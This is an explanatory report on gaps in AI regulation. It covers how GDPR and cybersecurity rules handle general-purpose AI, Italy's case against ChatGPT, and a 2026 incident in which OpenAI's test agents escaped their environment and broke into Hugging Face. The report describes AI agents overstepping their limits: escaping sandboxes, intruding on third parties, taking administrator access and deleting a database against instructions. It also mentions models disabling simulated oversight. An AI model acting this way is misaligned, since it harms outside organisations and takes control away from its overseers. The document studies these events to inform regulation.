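# Gaps in AI regulation: how privacy, cybersecurity and ethics rules handle the risks of increasingly general AI

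## What the three kinds of rules protect, and what general AI adds

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments first relied on existing data protection law, cybersecurity law and statements of ethical principle. A gap in regulation is a risk that these rules do not cover, or that they cover in principle but not in practice. Much of the concern about gaps centres on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, including tasks their developers did not plan for. The same model can draft a letter, write a computer program and answer questions about virology. How well older rules work for such a model depends on what they were written to protect.

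### Three families of rules

Data protection law protects people against misuse of information about them. The best-known example, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not later use it in ways that conflict with them. Under data minimisation, the controller may collect only the data necessary for those purposes. These rules apply only to information about individuals, so they do not cover other dangerous information, such as a recipe for a nerve agent.

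Cybersecurity law protects computer systems and the data they hold. Specialists usually describe its aims as confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the system works when people need it). These laws typically make it a crime to enter a system without permission. They also require the operators of important services, such as power grids and hospitals, to secure their systems and report serious incidents. Cybersecurity law overlaps heavily with data protection law. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach covers destruction, loss, alteration and unauthorised disclosure, which in effect applies the same three aims to personal data.

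International organisations, governments and companies publish ethics frameworks, which set out values such as fairness, transparency, accountability and human oversight. These frameworks cover more than privacy or cybersecurity law, because a value like safety can apply to any AI system, but they are also the least binding, since most create no duty that a court could enforce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international body, calls for a move from statements of principle to practices that people can carry out and verify.

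### What generality changes

The developer of a general-purpose model has trouble naming a purpose for the data it collects, because customers will find most of the model's uses later. A shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels does not have this difficulty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies purpose limitation and data minimisation as the GDPR principles most often in tension with AI practice, because developers train on data that somebody collected for other reasons and take more of it than any single purpose requires. The problem predates chatbots. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, points out that machine learning exists to find patterns nobody anticipated, and that the EU kept purpose limitation anyway as a deliberate political choice.

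Despite this tension, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, accepts that a developer can sometimes train a model on personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interests", provided it passes a test of legitimacy, necessity and balancing. But even a strict purpose rule governs only the personal data. The developer's stated purpose for its training data does not restrict someone who later asks the finished model for help with a pathogen.

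Data protection also assumes an identifiable victim. Its rights belong to the "data subject", the person the information describes. If an attacker uses a model to plan a chemical attack, the victims may be strangers whose details the developer never held. Before the attack, everyone bears a small share of the risk, and no individual has a complaint to bring. The GDPR does provide for assessing risks in advance, through impact assessments, but these cover the risks of processing personal data.

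Cybersecurity rules are often written with outside attackers in mind, though dishonest employees are an old problem, and companies have long used vetting and access limits against them. With a general-purpose model, harm can also come from a paying customer who uses the service without breaking into anything, or from the model itself. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) organises its account of the risks inside AI companies around insiders and misbehaving models, and largely leaves outside hackers aside. Misbehaving models are harder to fit into existing law, which tends to depend on whether a person had permission and what that person intended. This difficulty matters most in practice with AI agents, which take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. In July 2026 such agents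 intruded into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Misuse for mass harm

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. The most important cases here carry catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm such as mass casualties. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts based on work published before December 2025, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

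AI capabilities advanced quickly after that. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners because, according to Delaney and colleagues, the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

For biological and chemical weapons, the record consists mostly of precautions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Failing to rule this out is weaker evidence than showing that the models do help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says it is difficult to judge how much material obstacles, rather than missing knowledge, still hold attackers back.

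### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ in ways that matter for law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers an agent that ignores one instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

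*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, tries to clarify loss of control by distinguishing degrees of it.

| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily; losses below about $1.4 billion | A coding agent wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing |
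| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost | In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure until they pull the systems offline |
| Strict loss of control | Harm of the greatest severity, and permanent | Human extinction |

The dollar figure comes from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it caused $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that sum for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for a rough estimate of economic damage. Of these, eight fell into the bounded category, four into the strict one and none into deviation, so the team concluded that "loss of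 control" should not cover deviations.

The scheme provides useful vocabulary but is a weak way to measure events. It is meant to rate them by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. But the team used one dollar estimate for both, so the 12 scenarios cannot show where to place a low-cost event that is very hard to stop, such as an AI system that quietly copies itself from server to server and has so far done little damage. The absence of deviations also reflects what researchers choose to write about. Real deviations had already happened, including the deleted database, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some may be early warnings of worse events. They also describe all their boundaries as inexact.

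A regulator still has to decide how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. If the duty begins only at bounded loss of control, the authority hears nothing until the damage is enormous, but requiring a report for every deviation may produce so many trivial reports that the authority misses the important ones.

The likelihood of the severe degrees is disputed. Experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities, though models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and had become better at recognising tests. Almost a year later, the World Internet Conference still said the conditions that could trigger such an event were not well enough understood.

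### Risks from internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not the developer ever releases it. It is a setting more than a separate type of harm, since both misuse and loss of control can happen there, but it needs separate treatment because many product rules take effect when a company puts something on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to product regulation, from which AI rules inherited the assumptions that development ends before deployment begins and that risk comes from outside use.

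Neither assumption fits a leading AI company well. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview for about six weeks before announcing it. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. An internal model may also have access that no customer would get, including to the company's code, its security controls and the training of its successors. Delaney and colleagues most fear sabotage of the company's AI research, catastrophic misuse by insiders, and removal of the model's weights. Weights are the model's numerical parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

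These arguments are based on what the AI can access and do, and there is little public evidence of actual harm. This is partly because internal use doesn't bring the user reports, outside testing and press coverage that a public release does, so a lack of reported harm is poor evidence of safety.

### Harms from many interacting agents

A group of AI agents can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) groups these failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to work together (miscoordination), and agents with different goals can end up in conflict. In a market, where the public wants competition, agents can collude. A mistake that would be tolerable in one agent may also compound as others act on it.

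Such harms are hard to address with any rule that depends on identifying a responsible party. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue that these failures cannot be reduced to the faults of individual agents. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can at least change or stop the whole system. When several organisations share a platform, each controls only its own part and depends on common rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. Testing is also limited, because evaluating a single model in isolation cannot reveal collusion or miscoordination, as *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes.

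This is so far the least developed of the four risk classes. Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, apart from coding tools that hand subtasks to helper agents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the AI risk frameworks it reviewed. Some specialists nonetheless think these risks could lead to loss of control. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected people to lose track of millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen.

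### Four questions to put to a rule

Whether a rule does anything about a risk comes down to four questions:

- **Scope:** does the rule apply to this actor and this activity?
- **Trigger:** what sets it off?
- **Duty:** what must someone then do?
- **Power:** what can the authority do?

Suppose a retailer in the EU leaves its customer database on a badly secured server, and a stranger copies it. The GDPR applies because the customers are identifiable people and the retailer decides how to use their data. Even before the breach, Article 32, which Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification* reprints, required the retailer to have security appropriate to the risk, including encryption where suitable.

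The copying is a personal data breach, which triggers further duties. Under Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the retailer must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customers, as the legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains. The regulator can order the retailer to put things right and, for failures of security or notification, fine it up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

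Suppose instead that the retailer's own AI agent deleted the database against instructions. The GDPR may well still apply, since its definition of a breach includes accidental destruction and loss. The retailer would have to deal with the loss of its customers' records and perhaps notify the regulator. But the breach notification rules do not oblige the developer of the underlying model to find out why the agent disobeyed, or to warn other businesses that run the same model. If the database had held only engine designs, the GDPR would not apply.

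### Three kinds of gap

General laws may still cover a risk that one family of rules misses. Poisoning a city's water is a crime whether or not the poisoner had help from a chatbot, and people who suffer harm can often sue. Anyone judging whether a risk has escaped regulation therefore has to ask the four questions about these laws too. The gaps that remain take one of three forms, each of which needs a different fix.

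Sometimes no rule applies, because the scope is too narrow or the event that triggers a duty never happens. For example, a duty that begins at market release does not apply to a model that is kept inside the company. Legislators can close this kind of gap by changing a definition.

Sometimes a rule applies to a company but doesn't address the relevant risk. A chatbot developer that handles personal data falls under data protection law. It could have a lawful basis for its training data, store that data securely and answer every customer's request for access, while its model gives detailed help with a pathogen. This gap is easy to overlook because the company is regulated and may be complying in full, but closing it requires a new duty. Kwon and Casper describe a version of the gap that develops over time, in which an assessment may initially examine the right thing but lose its value as the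 company keeps modifying the model.

Some rules require the right thing but cannot be enforced. A duty to report dangerous behaviour inside a company achieves little if the regulator cannot tell when the company fails to report. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". More inspectors, access rights or protection for whistleblowers would help here, but a better definition would not. Working reporting channels seem to be lacking in many countries. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 31, 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment could not show from public information how many of these arrangements work in practice.

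## Data protection law: Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, read about the bug in the press and opened an investigation. According to the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the bug could also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and some credit card details. The investigation soon expanded to how OpenAI had trained its models, and the Garante ultimately fined the company €15 million.

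In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled that fine. According to *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026), it was the only fine any authority had imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI service. The case is still a detailed record of how an authority applies data protection law to a general-purpose model.

### Four weeks offline

On 30 March 2023, ten days after the bug, the Garante ordered a temporary limitation on OpenAI's processing of personal data in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023). The regulator gave four reasons. OpenAI had not properly told people it was collecting their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for training models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI meant the service for older users.

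A chatbot with user accounts processes data about the user whenever it answers a question, so an order to limit processing in practice shuts the service down. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, seven due by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven, and ChatGPT came back the same day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

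Most of the changes gave people more information about how OpenAI used their data and more control over it. OpenAI published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and linked to it from the registration page. It gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or requesting its deletion, and it let users keep their conversations out of training. It named legitimate interests as its legal basis for training. New users had to enter a date of birth. OpenAI rejected those who gave an age under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that they had a parent's consent. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe.

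False statements about people were harder to deal with. The Garante had asked for a way to correct them, or to delete the data where correction was technically impossible. In April OpenAI was still researching how to correct them. By November it had said that it corrected errors where it could, for instance through further training, and otherwise kept information about the person out of ChatGPT's answers.

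OpenAI did not arrange proper age checks until the end of September 2023, when it chose an outside company, Yoti, to estimate users' ages from selfies or check their identity documents. The ninth condition required an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI bought space in two newspapers, and its chief technology officer gave an interview to one of them, without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante also thought the campaign plans were too modest to reach the people whose data OpenAI had probably collected.

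### What the fine was for

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It divided the €15 million fine into three parts. The largest, €9 million, covered failings over legal basis, notice and children.

The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, and the company must choose its ground before it starts. OpenAI could not show that it had done so. The earliest document it produced was a draft impact assessment dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI replied that it had released a research preview, had not expected a mass product, and came under the GDPR only once Europeans took up the service. The Garante answered that a company has to comply before it processes data, whether or not the product succeeds.

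OpenAI's violation was failing to prove that it chose its legal basis for training in time. This leaves open whether legitimate interests can justify training on text from the public web. News coverage, such as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, described the violation more broadly as training without an adequate legal basis.

The Garante found that OpenAI's March 2023 privacy policy was available only in English and contained no information for people who had never used ChatGPT about the use of their data in training. That group potentially included the whole Italian population, compared with 1.8 million monthly users. The Garante also found that OpenAI required parental permission for teenagers but did not check users' ages. OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires a company to verify age.

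The second sum, €5.68 million, was for not properly carrying out the information campaign. It was almost eighteen times the €320,000 fine for failing to report the breach of 20 March to the Garante. OpenAI had reported the breach within 72 hours, but to the Irish authority, which was not yet responsible for the company. The Garante treated this as a minor violation because the bug had affected at most 440 people in Italy and OpenAI had fixed it quickly.

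The fine did not cover accuracy, one of the reasons for the 2023 halt. The Garante considered the accuracy problem ongoing and sent that part of the file to Ireland.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company guarantee the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's whole decision. The judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) deals with only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had no authority to decide the case.

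Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where it has its main EU office. OpenAI had no EU office when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission, recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier and finished them in November.

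The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing violations, and that the ones it had punished ended before OpenAI's Irish office qualified as its main EU establishment. The judge rejected the distinction, partly because a court would have to examine the substance of a violation to determine which authority was in charge. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to the Irish authority.

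Commentators disagree about what happens to the original complaints. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take them up. Christakis and Monga doubt that it can, because its jurisdiction depends on OpenAI's Irish office, which did not exist when the conduct took place. On their reading, a company under investigation in a dozen countries could avoid every fine by opening one EU office shortly before the first was issued. The judgment fits the law firm's expectation better, because the judge wrote that the case should have gone to Ireland. But the judge did not explain how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before the office existed, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

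Cases sent to Dublin also move slowly. The trade publication PPC Land, in *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), cites the campaign group noyb's figure that companies had paid only 0.6% of the fines the Irish authority had imposed on large firms. Noyb often opposes that authority, and billions of euros in fines were under appeal at the time, so the figure is a poor guide to what companies will eventually pay. Still, more than three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, no penalty for it stood. The Garante has taken the decision off its website and describes the removal as temporary.

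The annulment does not affect the power to take urgent measures, which had the quickest results. Article 66 of the GDPR lets any authority concerned take urgent provisional measures for up to three months, even when another country's authority is in the lead. The judgment lists this as an exception to the one-stop-shop. A national authority could therefore still order a halt like the one in March 2023 if it could show urgency.

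### The GDPR and a model that could help with a weapon

If the fine had survived, it would have punished OpenAI for failing to inform people, document its choice of legal basis and check users' ages. The GDPR's articles determine whether it could also deal with a catastrophic risk.

Articles 2 and 4 of the GDPR cover almost any automated operation on personal data, from collection to deletion, and the public web is full of such data. The basic duties apply as soon as a developer handles the data, even if it has caused no harm and launched no product. But if the developer has no EU office, Article 3 covers it only when its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there. The Garante therefore dated OpenAI's violations from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, although much of the training had come earlier. A US developer that trains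 a model and keeps it for internal use may fall outside the GDPR.

Suppose a developer based in the EU trains a model on scientific papers and textbooks. The developer removes authors' names, contact details and patients' case histories, so the text contains almost no personal data. It then sells access to the model through customer accounts. The model is good enough at biology to give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

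| Question | GDPR article | Rule | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 2 and 4 | Covers the processing of information about identifiable people | Applies to the few names left in the training text and to customers' accounts and questions, but not to the biology |
| Duty | 5 | Personal data must be lawfully obtained, limited to a purpose, minimal, accurate and secure | The developer must justify keeping the leftover names; deleting them improves compliance and leaves the model just as capable |
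| Trigger and duty | 22 | People have a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | An answer about a pathogen decides nothing about anyone; the article might apply if software alone cut off suspicious customers |
| Duty | 32 | Security appropriate to the risk | The developer must protect customer records, but the model's weights only if they contain personal data |
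| Trigger and duty | 33 | Notice to the authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach | A leak of customer records counts; the discovery that the model can help with a weapon does not |
| Trigger and duty | 35 | An impact assessment before processing that is likely to bring a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | The developer may need one for customers' conversations |
| Power | 58 | The authority can demand information, order changes, ban processing and impose fines | The authority can act on the names and the customer data |

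The developer could meet all these duties and still sell the model. No article of the GDPR requires it to find out whether the model can help with a weapon, to tell anyone if it can, or to add safeguards. OpenAI told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interests when it processed users' data to prevent crime and abuse of its services, and the developer in the example could make the same argument for monitoring its customers' conversations for signs of weapons work. But the GDPR only permits such monitoring and does not require it.

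Most general-purpose models train on far more personal data than this one, so their developers have more duties under the GDPR. Those duties still concern the people whose data is used.

### Could "rights and freedoms" include the right to life?

A defender of the GDPR can answer that Article 35 is broader than the table implies. It covers risks to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", not only of the people whose data the company holds. Life is a fundamental right under EU law, and the GDPR's preamble lists physical harm among the risks of processing. On this view, a company that uses personal data to build a model capable of helping a mass murderer creates a high risk and must assess it first. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company has not reduced, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before processing the data, and Article 58 allows the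 authority to forbid the processing.

Authorities have already gone some way in this direction. One of the Garante's complaints was that ChatGPT might give children answers unsuited to their age, a harm caused by the model's answers rather than by the use of children's data. In its defence, OpenAI described its filters for harmful content and the outside experts it had hired to provoke dangerous answers, so the privacy case gave a regulator some information about the model's safety. In 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X's European company after reports that users could get its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The inquiry covers several duties, including the duty to carry out an impact assessment under Article 35.

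In both cases, however, the company processes the data of the person at risk, whether that is the child who uses the chatbot or the person in the picture. The victims of a biological attack may have no such connection to the developer. The wording of Article 35 also becomes narrower as it goes on. It calls for an assessment of the effect of processing "on the protection of personal data", and then requires that assessment to cover the risks to "data subjects".

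It is also hard to argue that the danger results from processing personal data, because the developer in the example could delete every remaining name and the model would be just as dangerous. The argument is stronger for a model trained on the open web, which its developer might not have been able to build without processing personal data on a huge scale. An authority that wanted to test the limits of Article 35 would do well to choose such a model. Even if the authority won, the company would write the assessment itself, and the GDPR contains no test of weapons capability and sets no level at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

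The power to halt processing is the more promising half of the reply. The Garante used it to take ChatGPT offline across Italy within days, without waiting for a court. If a chatbot were giving out weapons instructions, an authority with a valid data protection complaint against its developer could use the same power, and the public would be safer whatever the stated reason.

OpenAI got ChatGPT back online in Italy in four weeks by improving its notices, forms and age checks. None of the Garante's nine conditions would have made the model less able to help with a weapon, and the order covered only people in Italy. The developer of a dangerous model could make similar changes just as quickly, and the authority would then have no grounds to keep the service offline. The GDPR therefore gives authorities a strong emergency power but no standard of catastrophic risk for using it.

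### AI agents and the Digital Omnibus

Ireland's data protection authority reviewed OpenAI's impact assessment for ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out tasks for the user, before the feature launched in the EU, according to *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Few rules other than those requiring impact assessments had by then led a regulator to review an AI agent before release, though this review concerned data protection.

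The rest of the authority's AI work in 2025 mainly concerned training. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its continuing oversight of how large technology firms based in Ireland train generative models. Meta and LinkedIn, for example, had to improve their notices, reduce the data they used and add protections for under-18s. According to McCann FitzGerald, the authority has not declared either company's training lawful.

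AI agents make several GDPR duties harder to meet. An agent searching a company's files may open personal records that nobody expected it to need, which is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation and data minimisation. If it rejects a job applicant without human involvement, Article 22 is likely to apply. If it sends customer records to the wrong person, the company may have to report a breach under Article 33. Whether the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face triggered that duty depends on whether the agents reached personal data. If an agent evades its operator's instructions without touching personal data, none of these rules applies, even if the agent is hard to stop.

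In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws that would relax parts of the GDPR. One aim, PPC Land reports, is to clarify that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI models. That would largely resolve the question that the Garante's decision left open, in the developers' favour.

The proposal would also require companies to notify the authority only of breaches likely to bring a high risk to people, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The Garante's investigation of ChatGPT began with news of a bug, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. OpenAI maintained that the bug posed no high risk and that it had warned users voluntarily, while the Garante took the warning as an admission that the risk was high. Under the proposed rule, a company that took OpenAI's view would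 not have to report such a bug to any authority.

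## Cybersecurity law: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, so it is hard to classify OpenAI under cybersecurity law as either an organisation protecting its own systems or a criminal breaking into someone else's.

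### The intrusion and who knew about it

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. In a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. For the test, OpenAI used versions that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them pass.

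The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. By 20 July the company had evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly a day later.

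Accounts of the discovery differ. OpenAI's statement says its own security team found the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Both may be partly right, as OpenAI may have traced the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face had stopped it and told the public.

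Hugging Face first announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's later investigation found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents began a further intrusion that gave them administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

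OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Other incidents in 2026

According to the complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases involving the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. On Apollo Research's scale, most of these events would probably count as deviations,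 since people contained them and the reported damage is limited. The attorney general uses "loss of control" more broadly than Apollo Research does.

Within about two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no access. Anthropic found the intrusions only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its old test records. Two of the three organisations had not noticed them. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

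### Who has to report an intrusion

The most relevant EU and US laws place the duty to report a cybersecurity incident on the organisation whose systems, data or product the attacker compromised.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | First deadline | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, and some smaller ones | An incident with a significant impact on their services | 24 hours after becoming aware | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
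| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold or supplied in the EU | Active exploitation of a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours after becoming aware | 11 September 2026 for reporting |
| GDPR (EU) | The controller of the personal data | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | 25 May 2018 |
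| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (US) | Covered operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial incident that the operator experiences | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred | When the federal rule that implements the act takes effect |
| Securities and Exchange Commission disclosure rule (US) | Companies that report to the commission, mainly listed ones | An incident in their own systems that is material to investors | Four business days after judging it material | December 2023 for most companies |

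### NIS2 and the two companies

The NIS2 Directive (2022) is the European Union's main law on the security of important services. It covers organisations that provide services or carry out activities in the EU, belong to a listed sector and are at least medium-sized. Medium-sized generally means having at least 50 staff, or annual turnover and assets that both exceed €10 million. The sectors include energy, banking, health, cloud computing and online marketplaces, but AI development is not a sector of its own. Hugging Face might still qualify as a cloud provider, and OpenAI through one of its other services, such as online search.

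If NIS2 covers both companies, Hugging Face had to manage the security risks to its systems before the attack, for example by controlling access and preparing for incidents, and to judge afterwards whether the incident was significant. Under Article 23, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, an incident is significant if it could severely disrupt the organisation's services, cause it serious financial loss or do considerable damage to others. The company must then submit an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

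These deadlines are hard to meet when an attacker works at machine speed. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. It then used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. It still could not identify the attacker. The information needed to do that, and to find out who else the agents had attacked, was in OpenAI's records.

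Article 21 of NIS2 requires covered organisations to limit the impact of incidents on "other services" as well as on their own customers. The test for a significant incident also includes damage to other people and companies. Agents that break out of a test environment compromise the developer's own network, so OpenAI arguably had an incident that harmed others and should have reported it.

But Article 23 requires an organisation to report only incidents that significantly affect the provision of its own services, and the attack on Hugging Face did not interrupt ChatGPT. The deadline also starts only when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. If OpenAI first became aware on 20 July, its public statement came about as quickly as an early warning would have. To argue for an earlier deadline, an authority would have to show that the June alert already amounted to awareness. Otherwise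 the warnings of May and June look more like what NIS2 calls near misses, events that could have compromised a system but did not, which organisations may report voluntarily.

National authorities can inspect the organisations that NIS2 covers and order them to fix weaknesses. For the most important category of organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, authorities can have a chief executive temporarily barred from managing the company. An authority could order OpenAI to improve the security of a test network if the company came within its jurisdiction, but NIS2 contains no standard for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to test there.

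The US reporting rules do not let the government halt a company's tests. The federal government can influence AI companies in other ways. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. But controlling who can use a finished model does little to restrict tests inside the company.

### When agents reach personal data

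In its first announcement, Hugging Face said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. Its duty to notify anyone under the GDPR depended on the answer, however serious the agents' behaviour was.

Some of the other incidents involved personal data. Stanciuc reports California's allegation that OpenAI's agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Where the GDPR applies, the employer that holds the records must report such a breach. OpenAI arguably becomes a controller too if its agents copy the records to its own systems, but it would reply that it never decided to collect them. Even if OpenAI were a controller, an order to delete the records would not make its agents safer.

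No US federal law requires every company to report an intrusion. All fifty states have breach notification laws, but these apply only when a breach involves particular kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a social security number. The federal rules in the table add duties for critical infrastructure and for companies that report to the securities regulator. The securities rule does not cover a privately held company such as Hugging Face, and the infrastructure act would cover it only if it met that act's tests of sector and size.

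Anthropic's case shows a further weakness in this approach. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them. Anthropic discovered what had happened from its own records, which it searched because a competitor's accident had made the news. The rules in the table do not clearly require a developer to search such records for harm to outsiders.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

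OpenAI said that its agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that it had reported the flaw to that company. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) is designed to address such flaws by requiring manufacturers to deal with them in the software and devices they sell that can connect to a network. The act's reporting duties did not cover the attack because they began two months later, on 11 September 2026. Its main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

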